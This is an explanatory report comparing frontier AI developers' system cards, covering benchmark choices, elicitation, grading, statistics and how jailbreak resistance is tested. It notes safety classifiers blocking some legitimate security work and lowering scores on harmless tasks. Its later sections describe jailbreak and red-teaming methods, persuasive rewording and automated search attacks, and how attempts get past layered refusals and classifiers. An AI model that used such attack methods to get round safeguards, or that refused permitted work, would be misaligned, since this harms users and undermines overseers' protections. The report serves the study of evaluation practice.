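# How Comparable Are Frontier AI Developers' Safety and Capability Reports?

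## What developers publish about a new model, and what makes two reports comparable

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes with a new model, reporting what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and what protects it against misuse. Some companies call it a model card or a model report. The cards that matter most to regulators come from frontier developers, which are companies that train models at or near the highest level of general capability. These developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and Moonshot AI in China.

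Officials, customers and outside researchers would like to use these documents to compare models, for example to see whether one company's model is better than another's at finding software flaws, or whether its protections hold up better under attack. Such comparisons gained practical importance in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5, and again a month later, when it treated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 differently. But each company largely decides what to test and how to report it, so similar percentages can measure quite different things.

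### From the model card to the system card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in a paper that circulated from 2018 and was formally published in 2019. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes model cards as short, readable documents that explain what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly.

A model is only part of what people use. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the software company Red Hat, compare it to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. They credit Meta with formalising the system card on the grounds that risk arises from the data, the model and the product together, so a description of the model alone leaves out much of the risk. Meta had published 22 system cards by 2025, and they mostly explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose and rank what they see.

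A report's name is a poor guide to its contents. The term "system card" is used for different kinds of document, and OpenAI and Anthropic use it for a long technical account of the tests on one new model. Google has kept the older term "model card", and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose for its Copilot products.

The reports have changed as much in length as in content. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 was 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong.

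### The documents around the card

A system card covers one release, while a safety framework is the developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The card gives the developer's judgment on whether the model has crossed the framework's thresholds. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI announced that this was its first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing it from step to step.

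Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which contain its wider argument about the dangers its models pose. The card for a new model covers what that model changes in the argument. For example, a section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 updates the company's August 2026 risk report on the chance of harm from a misbehaving model. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for Californian and European law. If a card omits a point, the company may still have addressed it in one of these other documents.

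Cards also change after publication. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and issued corrections two days later. Figures in three sections had used the name Mythos instead of Fable. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later. Among other changes, it expanded on the limits of the work and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Some models are covered by a supplement to another model's card. On OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site, the document for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. Anyone who quotes a figure from a card needs to note which version it came from.

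### What the cards of autumn 2026 contain

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Two days later, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the accompanying card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) also reviewed this card, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The table lists these cards alongside those for the preceding models.

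| Models | Date and length of the card | Main headings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026; at least 210 pages | RSP evaluations; cyber; safeguards and harmlessness; agentic safety; alignment; model welfare; capabilities |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026; about 28,000 words | Model data and training; internal deployment; model safety; robustness; health; hallucinations; alignment; monitorability; preparedness |
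| Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, headings after Mowshowitz | Available by 11 November 2026 | RSP evaluations; cyber; safeguards and harmlessness; agentic safety; alignment; model welfare |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, later headings after Mowshowitz | 17 November 2026 | Safety overview; preparedness assessment, including safeguards; model safety and behaviour; alignment and monitorability |

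The word count for GPT-6 Astra comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that summarizes the cards of 28 models from nine developers as trading cards. The heading "agentic safety" concerns models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. "Alignment" concerns whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. "Monitorability" refers to how well an overseer can follow what a model is doing, and "model welfare" concerns whether the model might have interests of its own.

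Even when the two companies cover the same topic, they put it in different parts of their reports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports resistance to attack in its robustness chapter. The card for that model's successor, ten weeks later, puts jailbreak tests under safeguards, inside the preparedness assessment. Anthropic's 5.1 card puts tests of its cyber safeguards at the end of the cyber chapter.

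The other developers differ from these two and from each other. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documents for five 2025 models. Google's document for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety. xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk, and Meta's document for Llama 4 covered environmental footprint and community governance. Mamirov and colleagues judged OpenAI's safety evaluations for GPT-5 the most extensive and Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 the most granular. All five companies have since released newer models. The Free Systems set includes Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from September 2026, xAI's Grok 4.6 from August and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 from July.

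Mamirov and colleagues also counted section titles across those five documents and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found 947 different titles. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Most of the sample came from Hugging Face, so the counts describe AI documentation in general more than frontier developers' documents. Still, they give an idea of how much work it takes to find passages on the same topic in two documents before comparing their results.

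### How the results come about

Most of the numbers in a card measure either what the model can do or how well the developer can keep people from misusing it.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including things the developer wouldn't allow in public use. If a model refuses to break into a computer network, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have. Developers therefore often run these tests on a version without safeguards. Anthropic calls one such version "helpful-only".

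The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A model that can run its own code and try again after an error will solve problems that the same model fails when it has to answer at once. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or from too little effort by the testers. More computing effort does not always improve the result. One of Anthropic's June corrections concerned Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5 had done best at the "high" effort setting, but the card had given "max".

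Readers also need a baseline for a score, meaning the human, model or tool performance to compare it with. In one biology exercise for the Fable 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz quotes, teams worked on research problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with an estimate of 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. The baseline here is the graders' opinion of how long unaided experts would need, so a higher opinion of the experts would lower the figure without any change in the model.

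The second question concerns safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing a model. Developers build some into the model, for example through refusal training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers also monitor use and limit who gets access. A classifier with a wide safety margin also blocks harmless requests, and Anthropic accepts this for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers block some legitimate security work.

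A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful tasks rather than a single request, but developers and testers do not all agree on how broad it must be to count as universal. To find such weaknesses before others do, companies hire or invite people for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Companies often report the results as an attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

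Residual risk is the risk a developer believes remains once the safeguards are in place. Developers don't measure it directly but infer it from test results, experience with earlier models, and assumptions about who might attack and how. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to its own increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than to a worse test score.

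### Four conditions for comparing two results

When two cards report different numbers for the same danger, readers can learn something about the models from the difference only if the testers examined the same kind of object, used the same test, put in the same effort with the same access, and interpreted the result by the same rule.

The object is a particular version of a model with a particular set of safeguards switched on. For example, company A might test its finished product and find that it answers 2 of 100 harmful requests, while company B tests its model with the classifiers switched off and finds that it answers 30 of the same requests. B's finished product may well be safer than A's, but we can't tell from these results.

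A single model's refusal rate can also depend on which variant is tested. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one checkpoint, a saved state of the model, but had different safeguards. In a test of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, an early variant without the outer classifiers rarely refused. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had always refused.

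Readers cannot always tell from a model's name exactly what was tested. In the introduction to the 5.1 card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1 with certain safeguards relaxed for approved users. One page later, it writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". This discrepancy may not matter much for a test of raw capability, but it could matter a great deal for a test of refusals. To its credit, Anthropic states in each section whether it evaluated Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1.

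Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test, and different tests can share a label. For example, two hypothetical companies could each report that their model solved 80 per cent of a set of "cyber challenges". If one took its challenges from a student competition and the other built copies of bank networks and asked its model to break in, both reports would be accurate, but the second model would probably be far more dangerous. Differences can also be smaller and harder to spot. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers report scores, are revised over time, so developers that use different versions are reporting scores on different sets of questions. Anthropic's September results, for instance, include DeepSWE v1.1, FrontierSWE v2 and a corrected version of a physics benchmark, CritPT.

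Effort and access cover the testers' time and computing budget, the tools they gave the model, and the help they had from the developer. If one red team spends a thousand hours on a model, with the company's engineers on call, and finds a universal jailbreak, while another types prompts into a public website for a weekend and finds none, the results don't show that the second model is better defended. Readers could easily conclude that it is, though, if the two cards report only "found" and "not found". SecureBio had 18 days from its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra to its final report, and it had the updated launch candidates for only the last seven. Finding no problems after a week is weaker evidence than finding none after three months, and readers can allow for this only if the testers publish the dates, as SecureBio did.

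This condition can fail within a single chart. Anthropic says its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, and that in some cases it ran the tests itself. Neighbouring bars may therefore show results obtained with different tools and different amounts of computing.

To be comparable, two reports must also score results by the same rule. Suppose two testers try the same 20 attacks on the same model, with the same tools and time, and get the same responses. In 5 cases the model outlines a forbidden procedure but leaves out the step that makes it work. The first tester counts only complete instructions and reports an attack success rate of zero. The second counts any forbidden content and reports 25 per cent.

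The rule matters just as much when a developer decides whether a score crosses a threshold. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Those reasons are sensible, but another developer with the same score might have declared the threshold crossed, and a reader who saw only the two conclusions would think the models differed. Mowshowitz has a related complaint about the biology results for Mythos 5.2. He agrees that the model falls short of Anthropic's higher threshold, but wants to know what number would have met it.

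Two published results seldom meet all four conditions exactly, but a mismatch does not always make the comparison invalid, because its direction matters. If company B had switched off its classifiers and still let through fewer harmful answers than A did with everything switched on, the mismatch would strengthen the case for B, provided that the rest of the set-up was the same and that B's classifiers only block. Readers can reason this way only when both developers disclose which version they tested, with what test, with how much effort and by what rule. If any of those facts is missing, something other than the models could explain the gap between the two numbers.

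## Why the same capability benchmark gives different numbers in different reports

To report a capability score, developers choose the questions, the form answers must take, the version of the model, and the tools and time it gets. They also choose how many times to run the test, how to grade the answers, and what to compare the result with. Two careful developers can differ on every one of these choices and still publish their results under the same benchmark name.

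Tests of chemical and biological knowledge, which developers use to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, are a well-documented example. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for such tests, in effect a checklist of the facts a reader needs to interpret a score. A study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025), applied the checklist to three system cards from that spring: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models are long out of date, but all three developers used some version of the same test, so the effect of their choices is easy to see.

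### The questions and the form of the answer

Developers sometimes run only part of a benchmark or modify it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, tabulated the tests that eight developers reported for their 2025 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, Anthropic used a hard subset for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while OpenAI ran 477 tasks for GPT-5. Google ran five tasks from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and left out two because of security concerns about internet access. xAI gave Grok 4 a text-only version of a virology test that normally includes images.

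Developers may have good reasons for running only some of a benchmark's questions, but this can change the score substantially. A model that solves 90 per cent of the easier half of a test and 30 per cent of the harder half scores 60 per cent on the whole test but 30 per cent if only the harder half is used.

The virology test that xAI cut down is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59 per cent, using a multiple-choice format with a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would probably conclude that o3 knew no more practical virology than o1.

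The second format, in which one or more statements may be right and the model must mark all of them, is harder than the first, in which exactly one is right. If a question lists five statements, a model that guesses will be right 20 per cent of the time in the first format. In the second, there are 31 possible answers, so a guess succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. A model that recognises one true statement but is unsure of the rest gets full marks in the first format and usually none in the second.

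Reed and colleagues suggest that the tie at 59 per cent could reflect the easier format's saturation point, beyond which better models no longer score higher. That point can be well below 100 per cent if, for example, some questions are ambiguous or the answer key contains mistakes. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out. But OpenAI did not warn how the format might affect the result, although it gave such a warning for another test, ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

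Readers can still mistakenly compare scores from different formats of the same benchmark. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports a VCT score of 58 per cent for Mythos 5.1, one point below the score OpenAI reported for o3 almost a year and a half earlier. But Anthropic had used the harder format for Opus 4. If it has kept that format, the comparable score for o3 is 44 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 is 14 points ahead.

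### The model, its tools and its attempts

A refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. A model that knows 80 per cent of the answers but refuses a quarter of the questions at random will score 60 per cent. For this reason, Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier helpful-only version. That version still refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks, although Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions.

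Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) highlighted the results of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Although the two are the same model, Fable scored 5.1 points lower because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The safeguards change the results of cyber tests. On most interfaces, when classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The classifiers flagged requests in every cyber test Anthropic tried, so Anthropic considers Fable's performance on these tests nearly identical to Opus 4.8's and reports results only for Mythos. An outsider who ran the same tests on the public product would in effect be measuring Opus 4.8.

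OpenAI notes in the GPT-6 Astra card that its comparison figures for earlier models may differ from the figures it published at launch, because they may come from later versions of those models.

Even a small change in elicitation can raise a score. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, a model can capture up to 16 flags, which mark the stages between running the faulty code and taking full control. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 up to 300 turns per attempt, and the model captured 11.80 flags on average. In a second set of runs, the testing software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it gave up early, and the average rose to 12.61.

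On longer tasks, the main choice is how much time and computing to allow. Anthropic used a test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics in which models study RNA sequences with measured scores, predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that should score highly. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Dyno had previously given the task to 57 people and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it.

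In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong response to the card, outside reviewers argue that this budget may have been too small to bring out the model's best work. They estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, but the wages and token prices they quote imply 6 to 15 times, excluding the cost of the processor. They want Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the present limit. They still agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the higher biology threshold.

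Anthropic ran a version of the RNA test with 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. But it also gave the models eight graded reports from earlier attempts to learn from, so we can't tell from the results what effect the extra time had by itself.

OpenAI described its o3 results as a lower bound on what the model could do, and most capability scores are also lower bounds. When two developers each publish one, the developer with the higher score may simply have tried harder to get the best performance out of its model.

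Even routine software maintenance can change how models rank. When Anthropic recently updated its VCT software to support the thinking and effort settings of newer models, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't regard these as meaningful differences in dangerous capability, which seems right.

Developers also decide how many attempts to allow and which to count. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try, it has about an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries, and a report could accurately give either figure. In the RNA test, Anthropic ran eight attempts per model. On average, Mythos 5.1 predicted scores better than 90 per cent of the human participants did, and its best attempt beat all of them. A developer that reported only the best attempt could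 have said its model outperformed every human expert.

### Grading and baselines

Grading is straightforward when a program can check the answer, as on ExploitBench. ExploitGym, a larger test with 869 real software flaws, takes more judgment because models sometimes break in through a different flaw from the one in the task, so an AI judge checks each success. In Anthropic's runs, each model judged its own successes, so a model that judges leniently would gain on its rivals without being any better at breaking in. Anthropic says this kind of check has been validated against expert-audited runs, which reduces the problem.

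Developers can summarise the same results in different ways. Anthropic's in-house OSS-Fuzz test has models find and exploit flaws in open-source software, and scores them from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for taking control of the program. Mythos 5.1 scored 1.0 on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. But the three models found a flaw about equally often, between 78.7 and 80.0 per cent of the time.

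Anthropic's ExploitBench results are hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took full control in 222 of 410 runs, or 54 per cent, and captured about 76 per cent of the available flags on average. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, gives a single headline figure of 100 per cent. To know how big Astra's lead is, a reader has to find out what OpenAI counted and how many attempts it allowed. Anthropic also warns that its results, obtained with safeguards off, may not be comparable with leaderboard scores for models in their public form.

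Sources also report ExploitGym results in different forms. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4 per cent, whereas Anthropic gives the number of successful exploits within two hours and within six.

The last choice is which baseline to compare scores with. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. Its chart showed that the new model did somewhat better than the old ones, but not whether that was cause for concern. Reed and colleagues left Google's scores unchanged and added scores from human experts to the same chart. The comparison showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed at about expert level or above, beating the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly falling within the margin of error on the other three.

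Reed and colleagues point out that the added baseline is also flawed, because the experts took VCT in a harder format than Gemini did. They would presumably have scored higher in Gemini's format, so the chart makes the model look better against them than it should.

### How much of a gap is chance

Even if two developers did everything the same way, their scores would differ somewhat by chance. A benchmark is a sample of the questions testers could have asked, and another sample would have given slightly different results.

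Suppose that model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.067

For a 95 per cent confidence interval, we multiply the standard error by 1.96, which gives about 0.13, or 13 points. So B leads by 10 points, plus or minus 13. The data are compatible with anything from B being 23 points better to A being 3 points better. To bring the margin down to 5 points, the testers would need about 690 questions.

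This calculation ignores something useful, however. If both models answered the same 100 questions, the questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help us tell the models apart. What counts is the questions on which they differed. If only A was right on *a* questions and only B on *b*, out of *n* in total, then the standard error of the difference is

√(*a* + *b* − (*b* − *a*)² / *n*) / *n*

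The table shows three ways in which the same scores of 60 and 70 could have come about.

| Only A right | Only B right | B's lead, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 ± 6 points |
| 5 | 15 | 10 ± 9 points |
| 18 | 28 | 10 ± 13 points |

In the first row, B got everything right that A did, plus ten more questions, which would be very unlikely if the models were equally good. In the last row, the models disagreed on 46 questions, and B's lead could easily be luck. Readers who see only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart. Developers could solve this by publishing a list of question numbers marked right or wrong, without revealing the questions.

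Repeating runs on the same problems only partly reduces the uncertainty in a benchmark result. Anthropic's 410 ExploitBench runs all involve the same 41 flaws, so they measure how reliably Mythos 5.1 exploits those flaws much better than how it would do on others. Small tests have especially wide margins of error. The Opus 4 card included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with only 33 questions. For a model that gets about half of them right, the margin of error on its score alone is 17 points either way.

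Confidence intervals also don't account for any of the sources of difference described above, such as the answer format or a mistake in the set-up. On 22 September 2026, for example, OpenAI had to revise Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

### What developers disclosed in spring 2025

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that readers could at least see how a developer made its choices. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and produced a checklist of 28 items in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline and the interpretation of the results. The checklist assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a perfect description of a poor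 test.

Some of the 28 items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Counting each pair of alternatives once leaves 23, the total Reed and colleagues use in their results.

For most of the tests in the three cards, two analysts separately judged whether the developer had satisfied each item fully, partly or not at all. All three authors then discussed the judgments and settled a few lasting disagreements by majority vote. They also sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. The Gemini card's review was slightly less thorough because only one analyst scored the card before the group discussion.

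Of the 23 items, 16 were at least partly satisfied in the reporting on at least one test, and eight of those were fully satisfied. No developer met the other seven. These figures combine the best parts of all three cards, and the reporting on any single test satisfied far fewer items. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

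The developers reported different details even for VCT, a test they all used. Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no labelled confidence intervals. Items missing from all three cards included a sample question, a full account of elicitation and a statement of what results would have led to a different conclusion.

The study has limits. All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were grading developers against their own standard, and they acknowledge that other people might score some items differently. They also chose some of the most detailed cards of the time. Other developers disclosed less. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for chemical and biological risks but gave no details of its methods, and DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't mention such tests.

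### The same criteria in September 2026

As a rough check on what has changed since then, the table applies some of the STREAM items to the biology section of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Item | The three cards of spring 2025 | Anthropic's card of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | No full account | Time, token and hardware limits for the two Dyno tests |
| Uncertainty and runs | Labelled confidence intervals for VCT from Google only | 95% intervals for VCT; eight runs per model on the Dyno tests |
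| Human baseline | VCT baseline from OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google | Expert average of 22.1% on VCT; 57 participants on the RNA test |
| Sample question and answer | None | None |
| Results that would change the conclusion | Not stated | A benchmark score for each test, but no overall rule |

The clearest progress is in elicitation and uncertainty. Anthropic now publishes what resources Mythos 5.1 had in the RNA test, and the outside reviewers could not have objected to the model's budget otherwise. Anthropic also reports how results vary with the set-up. It ran its second Dyno test, in which models predict which altered virus shells will assemble properly, under five conditions, with and without specialised software and training data.

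Its cyber section is also fairly detailed. Anthropic states how many flaws or targets each test contains, which version of the model it used and that the safeguards were off. These tests have no human baseline, so readers can see that Mythos 5.1 beats earlier Claude models but not how it compares with a skilled attacker.

Anthropic also leaves out the number of questions in VCT, referring readers to its earlier cards for a full description of the test. As in 2025, it sets a "notable capability" level for each test but doesn't explain how it combines the results. Mythos 5.1 passed that level on VCT, both long-form virology tasks and both Dyno tests. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of the higher biology threshold, mainly because experts who worked with it found its ideas unoriginal and its judgment poor.

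That relies heavily on a few people's opinions. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them. Two thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third rated it zero. The outside reviewers estimate that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in total. To Anthropic's credit, it published the disagreement, which McCaslin and colleagues also ask for.

### Saturated tests and secret tests

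Part of the reason for relying on experts is that many automated tests have become too easy. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test based on the Firefox browser, and Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so later models have little or no room to improve on these tests. If two models score close to 100 per cent, we know that both can do the tasks, but not which is more dangerous.

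Developers respond by dropping saturated tests. Anthropic has retired CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, and no longer runs a set of AI research tasks on which its models have overtaken the best human scores. It also plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that get past the screening of companies that make DNA to order, in this case because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. These decisions are sensible, but each one ends a series of results. If one company retires a test this year and another keeps it, readers can no longer compare their newest models on that test.

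The replacements are often private, for good reasons. Once test questions are online, they can end up in the training data, and a model may then remember the answers instead of working them out. Dyno has never published the sequences in its two tests, so Anthropic can be confident that its models had not seen them. In biology and cybersecurity, the questions themselves may also be hazardous. An attacker who reads a good question about the hardest step in making a pathogen learns which step that is, and possibly how to get past it.

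Secrecy about test questions makes the scores harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote that its 33 bioweapons questions covered "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Outsiders could not tell from this description whether a model had to recall textbook facts or plan around a practical obstacle. A high score would be much more worrying in the second case.

Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one sample question, with sensitive details such as the name of the pathogen blacked out. A single question would give readers an idea of the difficulty with little risk of contaminating the training data. For details too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print its statement in the card.

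A statement like this can reassure readers that a private test is sound, but it doesn't help them compare two companies that each use their own test, because each test has only been run on one company's models. To compare them, someone would have to give both companies' models the same secret questions under the same conditions.

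## How jailbreak resistance is tested and reported

A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, but people who test safeguards change their requests whenever a model refuses. Their results therefore depend on their skill and persistence as well as on the model. The results also depend on which safeguards the testers have to get past, and developers test safeguards in several combinations.

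### What testers attack

The simplest target for a jailbreak test is the bare model, protected only by its refusal training. The main jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) targets the model in this form. The attacks run over several turns and adapt to the model's answers, and a grader judges whether the model has given meaningful help with something harmful. OpenAI is still changing this test and calls the results "directional rather than definitive".

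OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new ways of training the model itself. In the finished product, an attacker also has to get past the classifiers, so the lower figure doesn't mean that people using GPT-5.6 Sol could get 41 per cent of such requests answered.

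Anthropic and OpenAI both run their classifiers in two stages. At Anthropic, a probe that needs little computing power monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second AI model, which helps determine whether to block them. Anthropic estimates that this design adds about 1 per cent to the computing required. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to flag conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then determines which answers to block.

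Developers also test these filters in isolation. OpenAI's system caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous biology examples in one such test and 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity examples. Anthropic reports that the classifiers for Fable 5.1 "fully saturate" its own test of harmful cyber requests, meaning they caught almost all of them. But each company chose its own examples, and OpenAI deliberately included borderline ones, so we can't use these results to judge whose filters are better.

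How well the layers work together depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose that, out of 100 attacks, 40 get past the model's refusals and 20 get past its classifiers. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, about 8 attacks get past both layers. If every attack that gets past the classifiers also gets past the refusals, 20 get past both. OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap by training GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

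The largest target for testing is the full product, including account monitoring. OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity reaches certain risk thresholds and can restrict or ban them. An attacker who needs hundreds of tries may lose the account before succeeding, although a determined attacker may open new accounts. Tests that let testers fail without restriction on the same account leave out this monitoring, so their results may make the product look weaker than it is.

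With Fable 5, testers also have to check which model answered. Opus 4.8 usually answers the requests that the classifiers block, so an attacker may get a reply without having bypassed any safeguard. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that a researcher had shared examples of apparent jailbreaks with Anthropic. The company concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

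### Success per attempt and success within many attempts

The most common unit is the share of attempts that succeed. It can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker usually needs only one success. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose that one model gives in to 1.4 per cent of attempts and another to 5.7 per cent. For 50 attempts, we get

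1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 0.51

1 − 0.943^50 ≈ 0.95

The first model looked four times as resistant as the second, but an attacker who keeps trying has an even chance of breaking the first and will almost certainly break the second.

The assumption of independence may be badly wrong, however. A success rate of 1.4 per cent could mean that 14 requests out of 1,000 always work and the other 986 never do. In that case, an attacker who tries each request 50 times succeeds with 1.4 per cent of them. The same published rate could therefore mean that either 51 per cent or 1.4 per cent of requests succeed within 50 attempts, and most real systems probably lie in between. An attacker who learns from each refusal can also do better than the formula predicts.

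For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to cybersecurity. Franco used two kinds of attack on each model, one that rewords a request persuasively and one that searches for a wording that works. Of the 15,652 attempts on each model, 2.72 per cent succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 8.19 per cent against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

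Success rates varied widely by category. Persuasion worked on Fable 5.1 for 45.6 per cent of requests about psychological manipulation, while all three models resisted more than 94 per cent of attacks in the privacy and intellectual property categories. When attacks that adapt to refusals succeeded, they mostly did so within the first one or two rounds of rewriting. If every round had the same small chance of working, the later rounds would have produced nearly as many successes as the early ones. So we would probably overestimate the danger if we put Franco's rates into the formula.

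The searching attack's rate per attempt also can't be compared with a developer's rate per prompt, because one "attempt" is a whole search, in which an attacker model writes several prompts, drops the weak ones and develops the others. Fifty attempts would therefore involve more than fifty prompts.

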